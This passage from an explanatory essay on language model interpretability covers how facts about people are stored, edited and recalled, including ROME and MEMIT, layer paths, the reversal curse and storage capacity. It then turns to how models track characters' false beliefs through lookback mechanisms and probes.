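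An associative memory would predict some of these failures, since editing the value for the key "Canada" should not change what the network retrieves at "Rome". The main synonym test is also harder to pass than it looks. The researchers changed a person's field, for instance from philosophy to linguistics for the Greek thinker Anaxagoras, and checked whether the model then favoured "linguist" after "Anaxagoras is a". But ROME's search for the new value is designed to keep the predictions after "[name] is a" close to what they were. The failures show that an edited fact is not knowledge in the full human sense, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that MLP layers help store facts in the more limited sense used in recall research.

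### Whether edits reach implied facts

A fact about a person usually implies others. If an edit changes the computer scientist Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should no longer say that he studied in Dublin. In an evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite, edits carried over to such implications about 50% of the time, compared with 90% for paraphrases.

Cao and colleagues made 120 edits to facts about well-known subjects in Llama 2 7B. They included two tests that require the model to combine the new fact with another one. Each score is a share between 0 and 1:

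| Method | Edited fact | Combining facts, test 1 | Combining facts, test 2 | Other facts about the subject left intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| New fact given in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.86 |

Holmov and colleagues think edits fail to spread because they suppress the old fact without replacing it. But in the last row, where the new fact was put in the prompt and no weights were changed, the model did even worse at combining it with other facts. So part of the difficulty may be in combining facts at all, wherever the new one comes from.

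The column on other facts about the same subject is better evidence of a fault in the edits. Putting the fact in the prompt left 86% of these answers intact, compared with 53% for ROME and 41% for MEMIT. ROME's key represents the person and contains little about the question, so an edit to Jordan's sport can easily affect his birthplace too.

Newer methods are only partly better. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 edits with its own method and with AlphaEdit, another recent method. Both scored about 0.5 on one test of combining facts and zero on the other, and they left 50% and 60% of the other facts about the subject intact. *ALOE* (2026) still lists damage to other facts about the subject and failure to reach implied facts among the known faults of current editors.

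If a network derived its answers about Obama from a working model of him, changing one of his beliefs in that model should also change his predicted views on related questions. An edit that doesn't affect those predictions looks more like a change to one entry in a record. But if the edit only overrides the output, its failure to spread is weak evidence about how the network's original facts are connected.

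### Making the computation skip layers

Hochman and colleagues tested, without changing the weights, which layers have to process a name before the model can give the right answer. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

They began by *locking* the name, which means copying its vectors after layer $\ell$ into every later layer:

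$$h^{(\ell+k)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for every } k > 0$$

In the Merkel example, layer 9 was the earliest at which the model still answered "German".

They then looked for layers below that point that the model didn't need. They used a second prompt, about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. To *isolate* a set of layers, they passed Merkel's vectors through only those layers and filled the skipped ones with vectors from the Gates prompt. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

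At each step, the search makes the longest jump that still lets the model answer correctly. When the researchers fed Merkel's initial vectors directly into layer 5, the model answered "English", so the jump had skipped something necessary. A jump to layer 4 gave "German". The next jump went from the output of layer 4 to layer 8. The search continues until locking the name's vectors gives the right answer. The result is a *minimal path*, a set of layers that are all needed to get that answer.

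To find a different path to the same answer, they repeated the search but let it continue beyond the layer where the answer first became available. The main results were:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer at which the answer is available | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average steps in the main path, counting the initial embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
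| Facts with an alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Average steps in the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Retrieving a fact therefore usually takes several layers, which don't have to be adjacent. For about a third of the facts, the researchers could join the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer. This could explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by changing a step the computation needs, even if the network stores the fact elsewhere.

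The name's vector at the end of the path was necessary for the right answer but often not enough by itself. When the researchers replaced it and the vectors in later layers with those for the other subject, the model lost the right answer more than 99% of the time. When they kept it in the later layers but filled all the earlier layers with vectors for the other subject, LLaMA failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%.

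Conflicting information about the other subject could have caused some of these failures. The researchers also put the final state into every layer, which removed the conflict, but the models still failed in 37% and 63% of cases. This test is also imperfect, because early layers don't normally receive such a heavily processed vector. A more direct explanation is that later words also read the name's vectors from earlier layers. In about half of LLaMA's main paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to both process information about the name further and pass it to later positions.

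The paths show how the models reach correct answers, but some of those answers may be guesses rather than recalled facts. Hochman and colleagues took their prompts from the dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits, and kept those that the model completed correctly with a single token. That doesn't exclude answers that a model could guess from a name, such as Merkel's mother tongue.

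Hochman and colleagues also point out that their search is greedy. It takes the longest jump available at each step and doesn't try every combination of layers, so it probably misses many paths. They also don't know whether a model uses the alternative paths when nobody intervenes, and these could be unused remnants of training. Where the paths ended also depended on which vectors the researchers used to fill the skipped layers. In LLaMA, the alternative paths ended at layer 13.9 on average with the vectors for Gates, and at layer 17.7 with Merkel's own earlier vectors.

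### Self-repair after damage

Backup routes complicate any test that disables part of a network. Hochman and colleagues relate their findings to the *hydra effect*, which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023. When researchers disable one layer, later layers can contribute more and partly restore the answer. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-2 small has backup attention heads that take over copying a name when the usual heads are disrupted.

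Suppose an attention head normally adds 3 to the logit of "Michelle", but later layers add 2 more than usual when a researcher switches the head off. The logit falls by only 1, so the head seems a third as important as it was in the undisturbed run. The researcher would miss this compensation by looking only at the final answer, but could detect it by measuring what each component adds before and after the head is switched off.

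Self-repair also makes failed edits hard to interpret. If the model still names Obama's spouse correctly after a layer is changed, that layer may have had no role in recalling the fact, or another route through the model may have produced the answer.

### What a claim of location can say

These experiments can show that restoring a vector is enough to recover an answer, that the answer disappears without it, or that changing certain weights is enough to produce a new answer. None of these effects implies that the fact is stored only in that vector or those weights. Each result also applies only to the model, fact and wording tested, unless further tests show that it generalises.

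To test whether certain weights are specific to the fact that Obama is married to Michelle, a researcher needs several controls:

| Control | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | Donald Trump's spouse | The change affects all questions about spouses |
| Another fact about the same person | Obama's birthplace | The change affects everything about Obama |
| A paraphrase | "Barack Obama is married to" | The result depends on one wording |
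| Another location | The same kind of change in a different layer | The change would work almost anywhere |

The control with another fact about Obama would distinguish a location that stores one fact from an access point, such as an entity cell, that affects recall of everything about him. It is also worth testing the edited model on ordinary text, because an edit can damage the whole model. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to move China to Antarctica, GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose about fiftyfold. Such collapses are a known risk when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt.

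Paraphrases matter for tracing as well as for editing. Benz and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three different sentences and found the strongest effect at a different layer of GPT-2 XL for each one (12, 16 and 20). A researcher who tried only one sentence might have reported a precise location that mostly reflected the wording.

Comparing an edit with one at another location can overturn a result that otherwise looks convincing. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness rather than facts about people, in a model with 7 billion weights. They used probes to choose 16 of its 1,024 attention heads as the likely location. A simple change to these heads made the answers more truthful, while changing random heads had much less effect. But when they trained the best possible change for each set of heads, the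 random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones. They also tried changing 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, changing that head alone worked as well as fine-tuning across all the layers, and the probes had not singled out any of the five.

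## How training shapes what can be recalled about a person

Nobody knows exactly which facts about Barack Obama appeared in an ordinary language model's training data, how often, or in what words. Some researchers therefore invent people and train small models from scratch on their biographies, so that they know every fact the models could have stored and every sentence they could have learned it from. The biographies list dates, places and employers, but not what anyone believes or wants, so these models show what a stored record of a person looks like when the training data doesn't describe a mind.

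### Memorising a biography without being able to use it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. They gave each one a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, plus a work city that depends on the employer. They turned these into six-sentence biographies using about 50 sentence templates for each attribute. One biography starts with "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and later mentions her early years in Princeton and her job at Meta Platforms. They chose every attribute except the work city independently, so a model can't work out Anya's employer from her name or university.

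One study trained models on biographies of a group of people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the group, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" It then tested the models on questions about the other half. The models could learn from fine-tuning how to answer this kind of question, but they could get the answers about the other half only from the biographies.

When each person had a single biography, the models memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A larger model that saw the biographies 1,350 times did no better.

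Training on five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, raised accuracy to 96.6%. Changing only the wording gave 41%, and using five copies with only the sentence order changed gave 70%. Mixing questions about half of the people into the training from the start raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with one biography each.

A model can reproduce a sentence about someone and still fail to answer a simple question about the fact in it. This is most likely to matter for people who appear in only one or two training documents. If a model fails when asked where such a person was born, its weights may still store the birthplace in a form that the question doesn't retrieve.

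### How varied wording moves attributes onto the name

To find out why wording matters so much, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to read the last layer's vectors just before each attribute in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe near the start of the text predicted the person's employer correctly at most about 2% of the time. Just before the employer's name, the probe was almost always right. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birthday and the university. A question supplies only the name, so most of those cues are missing.

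When a model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, a probe could read all six attributes from it almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. A second probe, given only the person's name, produced similar results. Across training sets, the second probe's accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions.

In the usual account of recall, early and middle layers add a person's attributes to the vector at the name. Allen-Zhu and Li show that this depends on the training text. Their probes read only the last layer, so they don't show which layers add the attributes. The probes also use small trained changes to the input vectors, so they may pick up information that a plain linear probe would miss.

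Training on text about famous people can improve a model's recall of obscure ones. The researchers added another 100,000 people to the training data, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about this group only. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from books and Wikipedia instead didn't have this effect. A model can apparently learn from well-documented people to attach attributes to names, and then do the same for others whose biographies have a similar form.

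### Three stages of learning about people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed this process through training in an eight-layer model, using similar biographies. They tested the model on each person with sentences it had not seen about that person, so memorised wording could not help.

The model first learns how common each answer is. If people come from 200 cities in equal numbers, it gives each city a probability of about 1 in 200, whoever the biography is about. Its performance then stays at this level for a while before it begins to connect particular people with their attributes. This plateau lasts almost twice as long if there are twice as many people.

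Although the predictions don't improve during the plateau, the network is developing the attention patterns it needs for recall. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by saving one model's attention patterns at different times and making a new model use them throughout its training. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained network, probably because the original model was then attending to words such as "was born in" instead of the name.

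The proposed explanation is that training corrects the weights by sending an error signal back from the answer, and little of that signal reaches the place where the network processes the name until attention connects the two. If some people appear more often than others, the plateau is shorter, but the model learns the rarest people more slowly. Training on a small group first and adding everyone else later gave better results than using either an even or an uneven mix throughout.

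As soon as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also began to give overconfident, false answers about people it had never seen. Learning real athletes' sports may lead a model to invent a plausible sport for a name it doesn't know, such as Michael Batkin.

When the researchers fine-tuned a trained model on new people, it lost much of what it had stored about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped only partly. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small MLP without attention showed the same forgetting on a toy task. The forgetting therefore probably happens because new associations overwrite old ones in the MLP layers, as we would expect if those layers work as associative memories.

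### How much a model can store

Invented biographies also make it possible to measure storage in bits. Choosing one of 200 equally likely cities takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits. An invented person has one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, and one of two pronouns:

$$\log_2 67{,}200 + \log_2 200 + \log_2 300 + \log_2 100 + \log_2 263 + \log_2 2 \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

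The work city adds nothing because it follows from the employer.

In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million such people. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per weight when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, the attributes of 100,000 people would fit into about 2.4 million weights, with a little more needed to record which names exist. The model that answered 9.7% of questions had 124 million weights, so it did not fail for lack of space.

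Models without MLP layers also stored close to 2 bits per weight if they saw each fact 1,000 times. This supports Nichani and colleagues' theoretical result that attention weights can store facts too.

By this estimate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined. But real models train under worse conditions. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored about a twentieth as much from facts that appeared 100 times as they did without the junk. When a special token was put in front of the useful text, they stored about half as much.

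Other methods give different numbers. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings of tokens, measured how much better the trained models could compress them, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar approach with random labels and got about 0.8 bits, which it reports as an amount achieved, not an upper limit. The 2-bit figure is the most relevant here, because random strings aren't facts about people and a model can memorise them without being able to answer questions about them.

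### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can recall a fact linking two people when asked about one of them but not when asked about the other. Berglund and colleagues named this the *reversal curse* in 2023. Their best-known test asked models to name celebrities' parents, then to name the celebrity children of those parents. A model might correctly name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name Tom Cruise when asked who her son is.

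An associative memory would behave this way. Suppose that $k$ is the vector for Tom Cruise, $v$ is the vector for his mother, and both have length one. The matrix $W = vk^\top$ stores the fact, and the two questions give

$$Wk = v\,(k \cdot k) = v \qquad\text{and}\qquad Wv = v\,(k \cdot v) \approx 0$$

The second result is close to zero if the vectors are nearly at right angles, so the matrix retrieves Cruise's mother when given Cruise, but almost nothing when given his mother. Storing the reverse fact requires another term, $kv^\top$. Training adds this term only if the model has to predict "Tom Cruise" after reading her name, and most texts that mention both probably start with him.

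*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) lists several explanations from later research, including next-word training itself, the way weights change during training, and uneven data. Most proposed remedies change the training text or the architecture, for example by also training on reversed text.

They also measured how large the problem still is, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. For encoded facts, GPT-5 without reasoning answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the gap may be smaller now.

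In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. However, a model could also choose correctly if it had learned only the link from son to mother. If "Tom Cruise" is one of the options, the model can recall his mother's name and compare it with the name in the question.

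### When the second lookup comes too late

Some questions require recalling two facts in sequence. To complete "The mother of Barack Obama's wife is", a model can retrieve Michelle Obama and then look up her mother, Marian Robinson. If it has to answer without first writing "Michelle Obama", both lookups must happen in a single pass through the layers.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The models first identified the performer, John Lennon, in early layers, then looked up his wife, Yoko Ono, in later ones. The computation can't return to an earlier layer, so the second lookup may fail if the fact about Lennon's wife is available only in layers it has already passed. Hochman and colleagues found that many facts have an alternative path through higher layers, which may be why models sometimes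 succeed anyway.

Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a network can use a separate lookup table for each step in a chain of questions when its vectors don't already contain the answers to whole chains. With 4,096 people and 16 relations, a two-step question could require two successive layers that each store all 65,536 facts, and this duplication would take up much of the network's capacity.

A network could avoid this duplication by using the same layers repeatedly. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tested this with invented people. Running the layers four times did not let models store more than about 2 bits of facts per weight. But looped models needed fewer examples to learn three-step questions about how people are related. Models therefore struggle with two-step questions at least partly because they have trouble reaching stored facts in the right order, which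 is separate from the limit on how many facts they can store.

Written reasoning has a similar effect in ordinary models, because the second lookup can start from the first layer once the model has written Michelle Obama's name. So if a model fails to answer in one pass, that shows a limit on immediate recall, but it doesn't show that a current reasoning model will get the question wrong.

### How reasoning helps with a single fact

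Reasoning also helps with questions that seem to need only one lookup. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared three models with reasoning on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and checked whether any was correct. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that they hardly ever gave with it off. The benefit was no larger for questions labelled complex, although there were few of those.

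Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from having more tokens to compute with, regardless of their content. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Longer filler helped only up to a point, and never as much as real reasoning.

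The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that gave the answer, and supplied the rest as a list. The list helped more than filler of similar length, even with reasoning switched off. They call this *factual priming*. In one example, the model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal after being given the first nine.

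Some of this may have causes other than priming, in which related facts make a memory easier to reach. Given a list of nine kings, the model can also continue the count. The researchers removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the right name could still appear elsewhere in a list and serve as a suggestion.

False facts in a model's reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. On the harder set of questions, final answers were correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. This is partly because hard questions lead to more errors at every stage, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

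Models don't automatically use the reasoning that works best for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models recalled more when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. It also reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, can improve how models search their stored knowledge.

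A right answer to a reversed or two-step question isn't evidence of anything beyond recall, because a reasoning model can reach it by writing down one stored fact after another. Researchers who want to use failures on such questions as signs of a stored record should test the model with reasoning switched off.

### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

Reasoning can't reliably produce an arbitrary fact that a model never stored. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly. It produced only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded, perhaps by inference or a good guess.

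GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in this test, so most of their errors were failures to recall facts they had encoded. But the facts came from Wikipedia, which models tend to be trained on many times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) included much more obscure people. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably name both the field and one real piece of work for computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations.

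Li also found that newer open models are barely better at recalling obscure facts than older ones of the same size, although small models have become much better at reasoning. Across 93 models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. The test exaggerates this relationship somewhat, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Still, the lack of progress at a fixed size is what we would expect if size limits how much a model can store, since a model can't work out an arbitrary birth date by reasoning.

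Updating a record causes a different problem. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, and then trained them on sentences that gave a new answer. The models switched to the new answer when asked for the cure, but tended to accept both answers when asked whether each was correct. None of the new sentences stated that the old answer was wrong, so the models were not trained to reject it. By contrast, a network that tracks what Obama believes has to stop treating his old belief as current when he changes his mind.

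## How models track what a person in a story believes

If an aide moves Obama's glasses, the facts stored about Obama stay the same, but a model of what he believes depends on whether he saw the aide do it. Researchers have used short stories about invented people to study how networks track such beliefs, and this is the best understood case of a language model representing a mental state.

### The false-belief task

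Psychologists developed the *false-belief task* in the 1980s to find out when children understand that other people can be wrong. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child then says where Sally will look for it. Sally's belief has to be false, because otherwise a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble is.

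Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open-weight models a written false-belief task. In one passage, John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket, either in front of him or while he is away. The passage ends with "John believes the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "box" and "basket". They varied which place was mentioned first and which was mentioned last, so that a model couldn't do well by repeating the most recent one.

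Only 14 of the 41 models reliably changed their predictions depending on whether John had seen the move. The best model, a version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. The average across models was 56.4%, and guessing would give 50%. Larger models did better, but the largest in the main test had only about 32 billion weights, so these scores don't show what leading models can do. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), GPT-4 answered 98% of one set of false-belief questions correctly.

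A model can also fail because it has lost track of the story. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) therefore adds questions about the character who moved the object and so knows where it is. If a model gets those wrong, its mistakes about John may have nothing to do with beliefs.

Some researchers suspect that patterns in how words occur together explain much of this behaviour. Trott and colleagues tested how much of people's answers a model's word probabilities could explain. For all 41 models, whether John had seen the move still helped predict people's answers after the researchers controlled for the model's probabilities. Word statistics therefore explained only part of the human effect. They could in principle fully explain a smaller effect, in which both people and models attribute false beliefs more often after "John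 thinks" than after "John looks".

This doesn't show how a model passes the task. Whether it uses a shortcut or tracks beliefs systematically, it would have learned to do so from text, so we can't tell which it does by showing that text was enough to learn the task. Researchers have to examine the model's computation to find out.

### Two people and two drinks

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers, tracks what characters believe. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the prompt's rules, characters know only what they do or see themselves, and the model should otherwise answer "unknown".

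The right answer to "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" is "beer". For the cup, the right answer is "unknown", unless the story states that Bob can observe Carla's actions, in which case it is "coffee".

As the network processes the story, it gives each person, container and drink an *ordering ID*. This is a pattern in a few directions of the residual stream that marks the item as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are the first person, container and drink, and Carla, the cup and coffee are the second.

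The network uses these IDs in an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a *lookback*. It works like a cloakroom, where the number on your ticket matches the number on your coat's hook. The network copies a piece of information, such as an ordering ID, to two positions in the text. The copy at the earlier position is the *address*, and next to it is the *payload*, the information to retrieve. The copy at the later position is the *pointer*. An attention head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address. Because the query and key match, the head attends to the earlier position and brings the payload forward.

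The table shows the three lookbacks. The examples for the first two come from the question about Bob's bottle. The third lookback is needed only when the story mentions who can see whom.

| Lookback | Pointer | Address | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | "First person, first container", at the end of the prompt | The same IDs, at "beer" | "First drink" |
| Answer | "First drink", at the end of the prompt | The same ID, at "beer" | The word "beer" |
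| Visibility | A visibility ID, at the question and answer | The same ID, at the sentence about who can see whom | Probably the ordering ID of the person being watched |

In the *binding lookback*, before the network reaches the question, it collects the IDs of Bob and the bottle at the word "beer", next to beer's own ID, "first drink". When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the network copies their IDs to the end of the prompt. These copies match the IDs stored at "beer" but not those at "coffee", so attention retrieves "first drink".

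The network now has the position of the answer in the story, but not the answer itself. In the *answer lookback*, the ID "first drink" becomes the pointer. It matches the same ID at "beer", and attention copies the word "beer" to the end of the prompt.

The network has to process the story before it reaches the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that storing an address with each potentially useful piece of information is therefore easier than preparing an answer to every possible question.

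### Testing each step

The researchers tested these steps with activation patching between pairs of stories. Each experiment used 80 samples that the model had answered correctly.

The experiment that tests the answer lookback uses two stories, each with the question of what Carla believes is in the cup. For the first story, the correct answer is "coffee". The second story introduces Carla before Bob and has tea in her cup. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the second story into the first, one layer at a time. Copying it after layer 56 made the model output "tea", so by then the vector contained the drink. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model output "beer", which is not the correct answer for either story.

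This happened because the copied vector carried the ID "first drink", which led to tea in the second story but to beer in the first. This is strong evidence that the vector is a pointer, because a vector that already contained the answer would have produced "tea". The model seems to retrieve the answer between layers 52 and 56.

To test the binding lookback, Prakash and colleagues used two stories with the same people, containers and drinks but with the sentences in the opposite order. They replaced the vector at "beer" with the one at "beer" in the other story, where it was the second drink, and did the same for "coffee". This changed only the words' ordering IDs, but the model now named the wrong drink. The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

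The researchers traced the IDs back to the names and containers in layers 20 to 34. Swapping the IDs there changed the answer only if they also froze the vectors at the drinks. Otherwise, the swap changed both the pointer and the address, so they still matched. In the same way, you would still get your own coat if someone changed the numbers on your ticket and your hook to the same new number.

The model uses the *visibility lookback* when the story says whether Bob can observe Carla. Copying the vectors of that sentence from a story in which he can see her changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying the vectors at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, copying either set alone failed, but copying both worked, as we would expect if one position held the address and the other the pointer. From attention knockout experiments,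 Prakash and colleagues suspect that the payload is Carla's ordering ID, which would let the model look up her drink to answer the question about Bob.

### How general the mechanism is

The researchers found the same steps in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They chose these three models because they scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who can see whom. Many other models did not, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was right 72% of the time without such sentences and 31% with them. The mechanism explains how some models succeed, but models that fail may work differently.

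It may also be limited to very simple stories. With three people, three containers and three drinks, all three models could still answer when nobody saw anyone else, and Qwen used the same lookbacks to do so. None could reliably answer when the story specified who could see whom.

The restaurant stories also contain no false beliefs. Bob is right about the bottle and has no belief about the cup, so the model never has to report a belief that is untrue. Prakash and colleagues did find signs of the same lookbacks in Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, a set of more natural stories in which characters can be wrong, but they call this evidence preliminary. The pointer appeared in nearly the same layers as before, from 33 to 51, but in different directions of the residual stream. Directions found for a belief in one kind of story may therefore not work in another.

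### Probes for someone else's belief

Zhu and colleagues had already used BigToM to look for beliefs with probes. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in another. The model then reads a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." One probe predicts whether the statement is true in the story, which the researchers treat as the model's own belief. A second probe predicts whether Noor believes it.

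In Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

The second result means the network must have already combined whether the statement is true with whether Noor saw the swap. She believes the true statement if she saw the swap and the false one if she didn't. A linear probe can't work this out by adding a score for each, just as adding scores for first names and surnames can't single out Michael Jordan.

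To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations of the most informative heads in the direction for "Noor believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, but its accuracy when Noor had seen the swap fell from 95% to 85%. Shifting the activations in random directions had almost no effect.

The results for DeepSeek-7B were much less convincing. Its accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories where it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering may mainly have made it choose the false-belief answer more often, regardless of what Noor had seen.

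Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) later found in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* that these representations improve with model size and fine-tuning, but that changes to the prompt can impair them even when the meaning stays the same. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that the representation of the all-knowing reader's view is fairly stable, while the representation of someone else's belief is sensitive to wording. A probe that works on one prompt may therefore fail after a small change to it, but that failure doesn't prove that the network has stopped tracking the belief.

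Similar probes work on models that process video. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found many attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video from which a probe could read what a character in a simple grid world believed.

### Bookkeeping for boxes as well as beliefs

The main objection to calling this a model of a mind is that lookbacks would work just as well for objects. Suppose a story said that the bottle on the left shelf contains beer and the cup on the right shelf contains coffee. A network could give the shelves ordering IDs, bind them to the drinks and answer questions about them with the same binding and answer lookbacks it uses for Bob's beliefs.

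Prakash and colleagues present their work as part of research on how models keep track of things in a text, and much of that research has nothing to do with people. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker to mark the beaker as empty. The model then never wrote an instruction to pour the beaker out.

Direct evidence now supports the objection. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a small set of directions that controls which colour the model gives as Anna's belief. The same directions were about 90% as effective at changing its answer about the real colour, so the network doesn't seem to store believed colours separately from real ones.

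A different set of directions, at the end of the question, separates belief from reality. The researchers call it a *router*. They took these directions from a text about another object in another colour and inserted them into the question about the cup. Every time, the model switched from the real colour to the one Anna believed, or the reverse, and it never gave the colour from the other text. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the router for beliefs cut correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to zero.

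Even the router may not be specific to beliefs. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), the same researchers compared beliefs with paintings, the past and hypothetical situations. A flower that is red in reality can be purple in a portrait or in Alice's opinion. Directions trained to control the answer in one context also worked in the others. On a scale where 0 is no better than random directions and 1 is as good as in the original context, they scored between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models. Beliefs were no more separate from the other contexts than those contexts were from one another.

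Those three models had only about 3 billion weights, and the text stated each belief outright. Working out a belief from what a character saw is the more interesting ability, but Steele and colleagues found that models of this size can't do it reliably. The sharing does seem to extend to inferred beliefs. In a model with 14 billion weights, directions trained on beliefs the model had to infer also gave almost complete control over colours it had to infer for a painting.

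Other research suggests that some components may be more specialised. *Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo models, which form during training as the models learn to separate a character's belief from what is true. These heads would answer the objection only if they were also unimportant for questions about paintings and boxes. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) offers suggestive evidence that models use shared mechanisms for working out what people think and what speakers mean. These mechanisms could be the beginning of a broader model of people, or both tasks could need the same bookkeeping.

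The objection doesn't show that the models fail to track beliefs. A network that keeps Bob's belief separate from the facts, and updates it based on what he sees in the story, is modelling one aspect of his mind, even if it uses the same mechanism for portraits. The visibility lookback is the best example, because it depends on a connection between seeing and knowing. But the objection is a good reason not to infer anything more mind-like from a lookback.

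### The distance from one belief to a mind

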